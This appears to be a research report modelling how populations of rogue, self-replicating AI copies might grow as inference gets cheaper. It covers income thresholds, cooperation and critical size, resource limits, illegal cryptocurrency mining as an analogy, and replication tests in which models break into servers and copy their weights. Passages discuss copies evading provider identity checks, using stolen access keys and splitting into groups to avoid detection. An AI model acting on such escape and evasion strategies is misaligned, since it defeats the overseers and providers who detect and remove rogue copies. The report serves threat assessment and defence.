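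| Running cost falls by a factor of 1.3 | $9,000 | $6,738 | +1.26 | 353 |
| Running cost and income both fall by a factor of 1.3 | $6,923 | $6,738 | −0.82 | 44 |

At the start, each copy makes a profit of $240, which pays for only about a quarter of the replacements needed, so the population shrinks. If the running cost falls by a factor of 1.3, the earlier best guess for a year of better software on the same chips, the profit rises to about $2,260 and the population doubles roughly every seven months, with no change in the model. But if competition lowers income by the same factor, the population shrinks slightly faster than it did at the start. Growth requires the exponent e, which measures how strongly income follows the running cost, to be below about 0.58.

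These results depend on an income close to the threshold. With the same s and m, cutting the running cost by a factor of 1.3 turns decline into growth only if each copy takes in between $7,738 and $9,760 a year. With a lower income the population still declines after the cut, and with a higher one it was already growing. If each copy takes in less than $1,000 a year, the population would not grow even if computing were free, because the copies couldn't afford their replacements.

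Qu's team point out that an agent need not be profitable at everything it does. It could stick to a few kinds of work that pay, or run only when it can make money. Since jobs vary in what they pay, a fall in the running cost will probably always make some of them worthwhile. The population's potential growth would then depend on how many such jobs there were.

The copies also have to reinvest their surplus. Qu's team describe an arrangement in which agents send part of their surplus to the person who created them. In the growing case in the table, the population would shrink again if the copies sent away more than about 56% of their surplus.

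Small populations can also die out by chance. If starts and losses happen at random at the rates in the growing case, a population that begins with one copy has about a 44% chance of eventually dying out, and one that begins with ten has about a 0.03% chance.

### Copies that share a fixed income

The growth rate above assumes that a new copy earns as much as the existing ones. That may be roughly true while the population is tiny and its markets are large. At the other extreme, the whole population earns a fixed total R, so any income a new copy earns is taken from the other copies.

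*The Energy Society* (2026) includes a milder form of this. It simulates agents that must spend energy on every token they generate and earn energy by completing jobs. If several agents solve the same job, they split the reward. Larger models use more energy per token, and an agent that runs out stops working.

When takings are fixed, income per copy is R/N, and the population settles where this equals c + ms:

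N = R/(c + ms)

With R = $1 million a year and the same costs as before, this gives about 102 copies at first, fewer than the 114 given by R/c because some of the money now goes to replacements. After the running cost falls by a factor of 1.3, the population settles at about 129. If running a copy became free, the population would settle at 1,000, since replacing that many copies would use up the whole $1 million.

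A population of this kind is always close to the threshold for growth, because it expands until income per copy falls to $9,760, just enough to cover running and replacement costs. Any fall in the running cost will therefore make it grow, but growth lowers income per copy until the population stabilizes at a new level.

For the first month or so, growth that only tracks the falling running cost may be impossible to distinguish from self-sustaining growth. In the next table, both populations have 102 copies when the running cost falls by a factor of 1.3, and both spend all their spare money on new copies. The copies in one population share a fixed income of $1 million a year, while each copy in the other earns $9,000 a year regardless of how many copies there are.

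| Months after the fall | Fixed total takings | Fixed takings per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 102 |
| 1 | 115 | 114 |
| 2 | 122 | 126 |
| 3 | 125 | 140 |
| 6 | 129 | 193 |
| 12 | 129 | 362 |

The population with fixed total income grows by about 12% in the first month, slightly faster than the other. At that rate it would quadruple within a year, but it has almost stopped growing after three months. An observer who could also see the copies' accounts might tell the two populations apart sooner, because income per copy falls in this population and stays level in the other.

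Real takings would probably lie between these extremes, rising less than proportionally with the population. If total takings grew with the square root of the number of copies, the same fall in cost would raise the population from 102 to about 163. If they grew with its 0.9 power, the population would rise to about 1,044. Growth would still track the fall in cost and then stop, but a tenfold rise could turn a nuisance into a serious problem.

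### A critical size for copies that cooperate

So far, we have assumed that the number of copies affects growth only by dividing up income, but copies might also help one another. Crawley and Tanaka compare this to a 1932 experiment in which goldfish kept in a group survived longer than goldfish kept alone. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. In its strong form, a population declines below a critical size and grows above it.

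In Crawley and Tanaka's cooperative model, all N copies work on one attempt to add more copies. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains κN copies. It loses a fraction μ of its copies each interval, so it grows if the probability of success, p(N), is higher than μ/κ.

To work out how p depends on N, they treat the attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the work needed grows exponentially with the depth of the search. They assume that going a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the remaining failures, and that copies can divide the work without duplicating it. The probability of success is then

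p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^−β

where p₀ is the success rate measured with N₀ copies, and β is the gain from collaboration. Setting p(N) equal to the required success rate p\* = μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p\*)]^(1/β)

In the paper's example, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the number of copies removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. Reaching 20% takes almost five doublings, so the critical size is about 463 copies. A population of 16 copies would therefore shrink in a safety test, even though 500 copies of the same model would grow.

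Crawley and Tanaka's model does not include price, but κ depends partly on how many copies the captured resources can run. The following calculations are this report's extension of their model. If running costs fall by a factor of 1.3 and each success therefore supports 1.3 times as many new copies, the required success rate drops from 20% to about 15.4%, and the critical size drops from 463 copies to about 93. If costs halve, the required rate is 10%, which 16 copies already achieve, so the critical size is 16.

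The critical size is very sensitive to running costs in this example because cooperation helps so little. The success rate rises very slowly with population size, so a small change in the required rate greatly changes the population needed to reach it. If costs rose by 10% and each success supported correspondingly fewer copies, the critical size would roughly double, to about 950.

The critical size also depends on how the copies use the saving. If they spent it on a more thorough search instead of more new copies, each copy would do 1.3 times as much work per attempt, and the critical size would fall only to about 356.

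A population below the critical size shrinks, so the model does not by itself explain a small population that stays level. An outside supply of copies, as in Cadotte's example, could explain it. Suppose a population of 100 copies loses 10% per interval (μ = 0.1) and κ is 0.5. It would lose 10 copies per interval and replace 7.8 of them, so an outside supply of 2.2 would keep it stable. If cheaper computing raised κ to 0.65, the same 100 copies would produce 10.1 new ones per interval, slightly more than they lose. They would no longer need the outside supply, and any further growth would make their attempts more successful.

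Of the cases considered so far, this is the clearest one in which cheaper computing can turn a stable nuisance population into a self-sustaining one without a new model. The copies must cooperate, and their population must already exceed the new critical size when costs fall. Stopping the outside supply after the fall might not help, because the population could keep growing on its own.

Different kinds of copies could produce a similar effect. Cadotte proves that two lineages which would each die out alone can grow together if each increases the other's reproduction. For example, one might be good at obtaining money and the other at setting up servers. Testing either lineage alone would then not show that the two can grow together.

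Crawley and Tanaka also tried other assumptions about cooperation. The next table gives their critical sizes and applies the same price extension to each.

| How useful work grows with the number of copies | Critical size | After a fall by a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 463 | 93 |
| More slowly, as copies duplicate effort | 1,714 | 185 |
| Levels off, because of a bottleneck | 550 | 96 |
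| Peaks at 1,500 copies, then falls | 761 (growth stops at 2,610) | 99 (growth stops at about 6,350) |

Cheaper computing lowers the critical size to between a fifth and a ninth of its original value in all four cases. But with a bottleneck or congestion, a critical size exists only if the gain from collaboration is large enough. If the gain is too small, the population shrinks at every size.

### If losses depend on growth

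The loss rate probably rises as the number of copies grows. If it rises by half a percentage point for each additional copy, as in the earlier example, the population whose copies each take in $9,000 a year would still start growing after the fall in cost, but it would stop growing at about 252 copies. Further price falls would raise that limit, so self-sustaining growth would become tracking growth.

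Rising losses could also cancel the benefits of cooperation. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, after the running cost falls by a factor of 1.3, doubling the population from 93 to 186 raises the success rate from about 15.4% to 17.4%. If doubling also raised the loss rate by more than about 13%, the larger population would shrink.

Making new copies may itself attract attention. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly points out that an agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine it took over. He thinks monitoring would almost certainly catch such an agent before it spread far. If each new copy caused the loss of more than 0.56 existing copies on average, on top of the usual losses, the growing population in the earlier table would shrink. If each caused the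 loss of one or more, the population could not grow at any price.

O'Reilly's objection applies to copies that move their weights between machines. A copy that buys tokens from a provider doesn't need to move the weights, though the provider can close its account.

Losses may also change over time. Cadotte gives an artificial example of two sets of rules that would each drive a population to extinction, but that double it every generation when they alternate. The example shows that a defence that works well under each of two conditions may fail if the conditions keep changing.

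If losses rise with the population, copies that cannot replace themselves when they are few and resources are plentiful will also fail to do so when they are many, unless they help one another. A population with fixed total takings will then still settle at some size, but below R/(c + ms).

### If the cost of setting up a copy changes

The calculations above keep the set-up cost at $1,000 when inference gets cheaper. If most of that cost is the inference an agent uses to find a machine and install a new copy, it should fall too. If both costs fell by a factor of 1.3, the population with $1 million a year would grow from 102 copies to 133, rather than to the 129 it would reach with a fixed set-up cost. The limit of 1,000 copies would also disappear, because replacements would become free if inference did.

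Other set-up costs may not fall. A new account may need a deposit or a stolen identity, and a new server may need a suitable chip. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. If the set-up cost rose above about $2,260, the population that grew after the fall in running cost would shrink.

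The cost per new copy can also depend on how many copies the population starts at once. Suppose it costs $20,000 to set up a server with room for 50 copies. The average is $400 per copy if the population fills the server, but a population that can afford to run only one more copy still has to pay the full $20,000. Larger populations would then grow more easily, even if the copies did not help one another in any other way.

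A change in the set-up cost therefore moves the threshold and the size at which a population settles, but fixed total takings still lead to tracking growth as long as running or replacing copies costs something.

### If resources run short

Crawley and Tanaka hold κ constant, so a success adds the same number of copies per member at any population size. They compare a success to opening a shared gate through which every copy can bring in others. A real break-in might instead yield a fixed number of places. If each success made room for 50 new copies and the population lost 10% per interval, it could not grow past 500 even if every attempt succeeded. With room for 65, the limit would rise proportionally, to 650, which is tracking growth again.

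Another way to include scarcity is to multiply the additions by 1 − N/K, as in the logistic equation. The table shows the population sizes at which growth is possible in the main example, with K held fixed.

| Fall in running cost | Resources never run short | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 463 | None | None |
| By a factor of 1.3 | Above 93 | 98 to about 4,050 | None |
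| By a factor of 2 | Above 16 | 16 to about 6,300 | 17 to about 500 |

With K at 1,000, resources start to run short before the copies gain much from working together, so a fall in running cost by a factor of 1.3 does not start any growth, even if K also rises to 1,300. With K at 10,000, the same fall lets the population grow across a wide range of sizes. There can therefore still be a critical size when resources are somewhat scarce, but the population cannot grow without limit.

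A fixed sum of money sets a stricter limit. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) simulates agents that start other agents and counts a population as having escaped when it reaches 100,000. If each agent starts two others on average, the population escapes 90% of the time, but a limit of 4,096 total agent activations prevents escape every time. If the limit were instead the sum of money that buys 4,096 activations, and the price of an activation fell by a factor of 1.3, that sum would buy about 5,325. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 24 for the same sum to buy 100,000.

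### Values that nobody has measured

The values of w, s and m in these examples are invented, as are the success rates in Crawley and Tanaka's example. They found some evidence for β in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, their estimates of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI allowed. With everything else in their example unchanged, the critical size would range from about 1,780 at the lowest β to 88 at the highest. If the cost fell by a factor of 1.3, the range would be about 189 to 39.

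Each estimate rests on only three data points, and writing an attack is only part of the work of adding a copy. Crawley and Tanaka say the model is not meant to make precise predictions. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the numbers, because the population needs a lower success rate whenever a saving lets each success support more copies.

There is also little evidence about losses. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents manage a service while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. The test combines copying with removal, but because the shutdowns run on a timer, it cannot show how quickly real defenders would find rogue copies. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI systems had shown an ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. Agents have since become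 more capable, but most of the evidence still comes from laboratory tests.

In a rough estimate accompanying Anthropic's October 2026 experiments, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a population of copies on seized devices might double in a matter of days. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the company said growth could continue if the compromised devices infected enough additional machines. This is the same requirement as before, except that the copies need to gain machines instead of money.

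The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.2 spread to all eight machines in a small network in four out of five trials. Each machine had an open port that needed no password, so the researchers treated this success rate as the most that could be expected outside the laboratory. A model on another server directed the copying. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the test showed neither self-replication nor hacking.

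In another test, the researchers ran a smaller model across 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, the 50-turn agent described earlier would take about 18 hours to write its 25,000 tokens, plus the time to read its input. Better serving software could therefore help an agent spread faster across seized machines, even though nobody pays for them.

In an invented example, a copy on seized devices takes ten days to start another and lasts nine days on average, so the population shrinks. If better software made copying 1.3 times as fast, the population would grow, doubling about every five weeks. As with money, the same improvement would not turn decline into growth if copies lasted only three days, because the population would still shrink, or if they lasted a month, because it would already be growing.

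Crawley and Tanaka propose measuring these rates in controlled environments with progressively larger groups of agents, and repeating the measurements for every new generation of models. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published tests of cooperation on hacking-related tasks involve at most 16. If the price extension is right, a critical size measured this way could also go out of date when the same model gets cheaper to run.

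## Did illegal cryptocurrency mining spread when it paid better?

Criminals have made money for more than a decade by running unauthorised programs on other people's computers, and this history is a partial test of whether such programs multiply when they become more profitable. People can earn new coins in cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Monero by using computers to help maintain the currency's records, which is called mining. In illegal mining, or cryptojacking, criminals use someone else's computer and keep the coins, while the owner pays for the electricity.

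Biasini, a security researcher at Cisco, pointed out in 2021 that mining software is one of the few kinds of malicious software whose return depends directly on a published price. That price can double or halve within months while the software stays much the same. XMRig, a free program for mining Monero, was used in 89% of the illegal mining attempts that the security company SonicWall (2023) recorded in 2022. The number of illegal miners should follow the coin price if income is what limits it, but the price should matter less if the limit is removals or a shortage of poorly defended machines.

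### Browser mining and the end of Coinhive

In September 2017, Coinhive began offering website owners a script that mined Monero on visitors' computers while a page was open, in exchange for 30% of the coins. Criminals soon added the script to sites they had hacked, and *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) found it on more than 30,000 websites. Its spread slowed when ad-blockers and organisations began to block Coinhive. Low prices don't explain that slowdown, because Monero traded at over $470 in December 2017. In 2018, CryptoSlate's *Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining May Have Reached Its Peak As Monero Prices Plunge* gave a price of $146 and attributed the decline in illegal mining to both lower prices and better blocking.

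Browser mining was still common in 2018. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) found a mining script on about one in 500 of the million most popular websites.

Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019, saying the service was no longer economically viable. Monero had lost up to 85% of its value in a year, and a change to its mining algorithm had reduced Coinhive's profits further. Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, then rechecked 2,770 websites that an earlier study had found mining, and only 24 were still doing so.

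This 99% drop exaggerates the effect of the closure. Some of the sites had probably stopped mining earlier, and revisiting old sites misses new ones. Varlioglu and colleagues searched the web for the eight scripts still in use on the 24 sites and found them on 632 sites. They also checked 500 of the original sites by hand, and 58 were still trying to contact Coinhive's dead servers, apparently because nobody had removed the script.

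Coinhive had supplied about 81% of mining sites, so most of them lost their software and their means of payment on the same day. The drop therefore reflects their dependence on one supplier as well as the low price of Monero. A rogue AI population that bought all its tokens from one provider could collapse in the same way. But few of the old sites had switched to other available scripts, perhaps partly because advertising paid more than mining unless visitors stayed longer than about five and a half minutes.

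### How mining malware responded to a loss of income

Mining malware runs continuously on an infected machine, so it resembles a rogue copy more closely than a browser script does. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, examined about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to early 2019. They extracted the wallet addresses that received the coins and looked up payments to those wallets in data published by mining pools, which are groups of miners that share work and rewards. They then grouped samples that shared wallets or servers into campaigns.

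They found that mining pools had paid 2,235 Monero campaigns about 741,000 coins, or 4.37% of all Monero in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million when paid out, or roughly $12 million a year, enough to run about 1,400 AI copies at the illustrative $1 an hour. The ten largest campaigns mined 60% of the coins. About nine in ten campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins each, which at the average value of $78 a coin would not have paid for one copy for a year.

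More campaigns started as the price rose. The study's breakdown by campaign size implies that about 180 campaigns started in 2016, 850 in 2017 and 1,060 in 2018. The price fell for most of 2018, but at least 440 of that year's campaigns had started and stopped by early April, which means many began near the peak.

Monero's developers changed the mining algorithm in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019 to discourage specialised mining chips. After each change, miners that had not been updated earned nothing. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil report that 72% of the campaigns had stopped after the first change, 89% after the second and 96% after the third. These percentages are cumulative and include campaigns that had ended earlier for other reasons. Of the campaigns still active after the April change, about 61% had stopped after the October one. Nearly two-thirds of the rest had stopped after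 the March change, although the falling price may have contributed and some operators may still have been updating their miners.

This study counted a campaign as over when its payments stopped, but the mining programs often kept running uselessly on infected machines because the victims were still paying for the electricity. A rogue AI copy that lost its income would likewise shut down much sooner if it rented its computing than if it ran on a seized machine.

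Operators who wanted to keep earning had to update every infected machine or pay for new infections. The algorithm changes therefore raised the cost of maintaining the population of infected machines without changing the coin price. Larger campaigns were more likely to survive. A third of those that had mined more than 10,000 coins were active after the October change, compared with 9% of those that had mined fewer than 100. That may be partly because campaigns that last longer have more time to mine coins.

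### Mining activity and coin prices from 2018 to 2026

The clearest evidence that illegal mining follows the price of cryptocurrency comes from Cisco. Biasini compared the price of Monero with how often the company's network sensors detected mining traffic between 2018 and mid-2021. The two moved almost identically except for a short period in early 2021, and activity was highest when Monero reached a record price. The close match surprised him because he had expected criminals to need more time to set up their operations. However, he reported no statistical test, and alerts can also increase when a security company gains customers or improves its sensors.

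Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the share of organisations with signs of illegal mining in the cloud fell from 23% in July–September 2020 to 17% in December 2020–February 2021, even though coin prices rose. According to CoinDesk, mining connections were least common when prices were highest, perhaps because criminals mined while coins were cheap and sold them later. Palo Alto Networks warned that it had too little data to draw firm conclusions. Its figures also end before Monero's peak in spring 2021, and a few heavily infected organisations could produce more alerts even as the share of affected organisations fell.

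SonicWall's yearly counts cover a longer period. The table gives the price of whichever coin the sources discuss. Monero's price tends to follow Bitcoin's, though not exactly.

| Year | Illegal mining attempts | Change from previous year | Coin prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57.5 million | | Monero fell for most of the year |
| 2019 | 64.1 million | +11% | Bitcoin recovered in the first half |
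| 2020 | 81.9 million | +28% | Monero rose sharply late in the year |
| 2021 | 97.1 million | +19% | Monero reached a record in spring |
| 2022 | 139.3 million | +43% | Bitcoin fell by about two-thirds |

In 2022, attempts at illegal mining rose even though mining paid less. December had 30.4 million, ten times as many as November, but the other eleven months together still exceeded the total for 2021. SonicWall (2024) counted 1.05 billion attempts in 2023, 659% more than in 2022.

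SonicWall's figures count attempted attacks on its customers, not successful infections, and one large campaign can dominate a month. The yearly totals also don't show big changes within a year. SonicWall's *Cryptojacking in 2019* (2019) reported 52.7 million attempts in the first half of that year, which leaves only about 11 million for the second half if that count is comparable with the yearly total.

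The later evidence is thinner. Hindustan Times' *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company GreyNoise that illegal mining rose about 20% in 2025, and attributes part of the increase to high coin prices. Prices fell in 2026, but no comparable count shows whether illegal mining fell too. CNews' *На криптоджекинг пришлось 63% активности вредоносных семейств* (2026) cites a Russian security company's data for the first half of the year, in which miners accounted for 63% of the activity of identified malware families. That share could rise without any increase in mining if other malware became less active.

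In late October, the computing power used to mine Monero was 4.9% below its January peak, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). Most of that mining may be lawful, so the figure is weak evidence about illegal mining.

Higher prices probably attract more illegal mining, and Cisco's data suggest that the response can be quick. But price alone cannot explain the rise in 2022 or the enormous one in 2023. Price is also an imperfect measure of income. A currency pays out roughly the same number of coins a day however many machines mine it, so each machine earns fewer coins when a higher price draws in more miners. When the price falls, lawful miners who can't cover their electricity bills may leave, and illegal miners with no electricity bill then get a larger share.

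### Police, blocking and more profitable crimes

SonicWall attributed the rise in 2022 and 2023 to criminals moving away from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Police in several countries had arrested members of well-known ransomware gangs, and one gang, AstraLocker, said it was switching to mining. In the first half of 2023, SonicWall (2023) recorded 41% fewer ransomware attempts and 399% more mining attempts than a year earlier. SonicWall's announcement, republished by Learning Counsel (2023), also mentions sanctions and victims who refused to pay.

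This explanation fits the direction of the change better than its size. In 2023, ransomware attempts fell by about 176 million, while mining attempts rose by more than 900 million. A gang may make many more attempts when it mines than when it extorts, but SonicWall's counts cannot show how many criminals switched.

If criminals did switch to mining, it spread because it became more attractive than the alternatives, even while its return was falling. Rogue AI copies would face similar choices. Cheaper inference might make one kind of fraud profitable, but the copies could move to it from other work, and their number would grow only if their total income rose.

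Police action seems to have deterred miners less. A court sentenced one Nebraska man to a year in prison for mining nearly $1 million in coins and leaving his victims with more than $3.5 million in cloud bills.

Blocking has had a clearer effect. It coincided with Coinhive's slower growth at a time of high prices, and Unit 42's *Cloud Threat Report 1H 2021* (2021) suggests that organisations were also blocking miners in the cloud more actively. Criminals also consider the risk of detection. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found users of criminal forums advising one another to keep a mining botnet below 2,000 machines to make it last longer. This is some evidence that losses rise with the size of a population, or at least that the people running one think so.

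Illegal miners also compete for machines. SonicWall describes malware that removes existing mining software from a machine before installing its own. A higher coin price does not increase the number of machines, but it makes these contested ones more valuable and can make weaker ones worth infecting. Alex Delamotte of the security company SentinelOne told Hindustan Times that criminals had moved from company servers to personal laptops and phones because Monero, which such devices can mine, had become more valuable.

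### What mining can and cannot show about AI copies

Some mining programs spread from machine to machine automatically, but people choose the targets, install the updates and collect the money. When one mining pool banned wallets that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had reported, the operators moved to other pools. AI copies might make such changes faster, and at any hour, but they might also make mistakes that an experienced criminal would avoid.

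People who profit from illegal mining may spend the money on something other than infecting more machines. The earlier growth rate is based on a rogue population that spends its whole surplus on new copies. Such a population could respond to higher profits more strongly than illegal mining has, if it could find enough machines or customers.

Mining also makes poor use of stolen computing. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the security company Sysdig that each dollar of coins costs victims $53 in computing. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, $53 of computing could run it for 53 hours on a machine that suited its model, while the mined dollar would pay for only one hour. Seized machines could therefore be useful to a rogue population even if mining on them earns little.

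Michael Clark, who leads threat research at Sysdig, does not think advanced AI models are yet good enough at finding targets to justify their extra cost over the simple bots criminals already use. Cheaper inference could make the models worth using by reducing that extra cost.

The most important difference is that these studies track the coin price rather than the cost of computing. A higher coin price raises the income from every infected machine, while cheaper computing lowers an AI copy's expenses and perhaps its income too.

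Illegal mining can earn less when computing gets cheaper for competitors, as happened with Bitcoin. In Bitcoin's early years, an ordinary computer could mine it profitably, and a 2014 study that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil cite found that malware had mined at least 4,500 bitcoins, then worth about $3.2 million. Lawful miners then bought specialised chips that did the same calculations far more cheaply. Because the number of new coins did not grow with the computing power, miners with these chips earned nearly all of them. When Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil checked the Bitcoin wallets in their malware samples, they found less than $5,000 in earnings from the pools they could query. Criminals had mostly moved to Monero, which ordinary computers could still mine.

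## What would limit the population if running a copy cost almost nothing?

If inference became almost free, a rogue population would still need machines, accounts and some way to avoid removal. Its size would depend on whichever of these was scarcest relative to what it needed. Ecologists call this principle Liebig's law of the minimum, after the German chemist Justus von Liebig, who popularised it for crops in the nineteenth century. Crop growth depends on the scarcest nutrient in the same way, so adding nitrogen to a field that lacks phosphorus does almost nothing.

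For a rogue population, the law makes the carrying capacity the smallest of several limits:

K = min(R/c, M, A)

R/c is the number of copies the population can afford, M is the number that fit on the machines it can reach, and A is the number its provider accounts can support. In an invented example, the population takes in $1 million a year, can reach machines with room for 5,000 copies, and has 40 accounts that can each support 20 copies.

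| Running cost per hour | Copies the money supports | Copies the accounts support | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 114 | 800 | 114 |
| $0.10 | 1,142 | 800 | 800 |
| $0.01 | 11,416 | 800 | 800 |

The first tenfold price cut makes the population seven times as large, and the second adds nobody.

Unlike a crop, which cannot turn spare nitrogen into the phosphorus it lacks, a population of copies may be able to use spare money to buy more accounts. Suppose that obtaining an account and replacing it as needed costs $2,000 a year, or $100 for each copy it supports. With inference at one cent an hour, each copy would cost about $188 a year, and $1 million would pay for about 5,330 copies. The limit would then be the number of machines, which can run only 5,000. A shortage therefore matters most when money cannot relieve it, or when the price of relieving it does not fall with the price of inference.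 The cost of replacing lost copies does not fall with the price of inference either, which is why the earlier example was limited to 1,000 copies even with free computing.

### Machines with enough memory

Even if inference were free, each copy would still need a machine with enough memory to hold the model. In Palisade's replication tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the weights of a model with 122 billion parameters took up about 119 gigabytes, so each new copy needed a server with two H100 chips. Models with 27 and 35 billion parameters each ran on a single A100, an older data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

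Only a small fraction of publicly accessible servers have suitable chips. Palisade's researchers think that finding suitable, poorly defended servers would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. There seems to be no public count of vulnerable machines by memory size, so nobody can reliably estimate M.

Suitable machines would get harder to find as the population grew. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting the number of copies gained per success fall as the population grows when computing power, login credentials or recruitable AI systems run short. If 10,000 suitable machines existed and the copies already held half of them, a random search would find new ones at half the original rate.

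M can still rise over time. Palisade's researchers expect capable models to keep shrinking and companies to keep installing more GPUs. Either trend would add suitable machines even if the cost per token stayed the same.

### The total supply of chips

A population that rents its computing can draw on a much larger stock of hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Extrapolating from that forecast at a steady growth rate would give the equivalent of about 39 million H100s by November 2026.

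If eight H100s run 50 copies, as in the earlier example, a million copies would need 160,000 H100s, or about 0.4% of that stock. If the model were so large that eight H100s could run only five copies, a million would need about 4%.

The world's chip supply would therefore hardly limit a population of hundreds or thousands of copies. It starts to matter at millions, but running costs probably wouldn't stay near zero at that size. Copies seeking 4% of the world's AI chips would bid against every other customer, and rents had already risen in 2026 without any such buyer.

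### Can providers refuse to sell?

Most of these chips sit in data centres whose owners can choose whom to serve. Some therefore argue that it is easier to stop rogue copies from paying for computing than to stop the crimes that fund them. Fraud can reach anyone with an email address, and police often cannot identify the thief. Comparatively few companies rent out the hardware that a capable model needs, and they can ask customers to prove who they are, look for suspicious workloads and close accounts. A population of rogue copies might therefore steal a great deal of money but be unable to spend it on running more copies.

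The argument is stronger for closed models, because only the developer and its partners can run them. RepliBench also gives it some support, since none of the models AISI tested in 2025 could pass the identity checks. But those models are now old, and an agent that could not pass a check might find a person willing to complete it on the agent's behalf.

Checks would also have to be strict almost everywhere. Providers differ in how strictly they check customers, and a population would need only a few lenient ones, perhaps in countries that wanted the business. Providers also have a financial incentive to be lenient, because rogue copies that pay their bills are profitable customers.

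Identity checks don't prevent someone from using stolen access to an account whose owner has already passed them. In August 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, disclosed that an attacker had obtained one of its access keys for AI models through a badly secured internal application. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. At $1 per copy per hour, that would have kept about 1,190 copies running throughout. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no large bill to alert METR to the theft.

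A spending limit or an alert about unusual use might have ended this theft much sooner. Such controls limit how long a stolen account lasts, so the copies have to keep finding new ones. At that rate of use, 1,190 copies would need about 17 thefts of this size a year.

### Models that fit on ordinary computers

The main reply to the argument about providers is that a copy may not need one. The prototype virus that Clark described runs on a 2025 open-weight model that fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so no company could monitor its requests or cut off its access.

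Palisade's results show how capable models of roughly this size had become by May 2026. A run counted as a success if the agent broke into the test server and left a working copy of the model there. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | One A100 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
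| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |

The smallest model did best and matched GPT-5.4, a much more expensive closed model. The two 35-billion-parameter models need the same amount of memory, but only the newer one produced any working copies. In another test, the 27-billion-parameter model received a single instruction and spread from one server to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Success rates would be lower against well-defended servers.

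An A100 is not an ordinary computer, but Palisade's researchers say that both of the successful single-chip models are within reach of consumer hardware, which here means an expensive gaming computer rather than the average laptop. At one byte per parameter, the weights of the 27-billion-parameter model take up 27 gigabytes, and the best gaming cards have 32 gigabytes of memory. Models of this size still struggled to replicate on the weaker devices in Anthropic's October tests.

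The most capable open-weight models are far too big for any home computer. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that the hardware for a frontier model costs about a million dollars. The post argues that the open-weight Kimi K3 is already capable enough to be dangerous as a self-replicator and that cost is the obstacle. It predicts self-replicating weights by the end of 2027, based on little more than the author's judgement and an answer from an AI forecasting service.

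Smaller models therefore let copies avoid the providers, but they are less capable. A copy running GLM-4.7-Flash, which got most of the earlier data-analysis tasks wrong, would have trouble earning money. It might not need to if it ran on a seized machine, because the machine's owner would pay for the electricity.

So the reply works best for populations that spread by breaking into machines. A population that needs skilled copies to earn its income would still depend on large models and on the companies that can run them. Some copies might pay for a better model while they could and use a small local one whenever a provider closed their account.

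### Victims and customers

A shortage of victims or customers limits how much money a population of copies can take in. If computing were free, copies would no longer need income to stay running, but they would still need it to pay for anything whose price had not fallen, such as replacement accounts.

The FBI recorded about 453,000 complaints of online fraud in the United States in 2025. If 100,000 copies somehow took over all of this fraud, each would have about four and a half victims a year. With a million copies, there would be fewer than one victim for every two copies. The real number of victims is larger, since these are only the reported cases in one country, but cheaper inference does not increase the number of people with savings to steal.

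Lawful customers are less fixed in number, but rogue copies would have to compete for them with lawful users of the same cheap AI.

### Larger populations may be easier to find

Detection could limit a population even if it had unlimited machines, accounts and money. In the earlier model, where losses rise with the number of copies, such a population settles at r/h, the growth rate divided by the amount each extra copy adds to the loss rate. With the same values as before, that is 100 copies, only nine more than when K was 1,000. If defenders responded a hundred times more weakly, the limit would be 10,000.

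The copies could try to avoid this by splitting into groups with separate accounts and servers, so that defenders who found one group would learn little about the others. If each group's losses depended only on its own size, ten groups could reach 100 copies each, or 1,000 in total.

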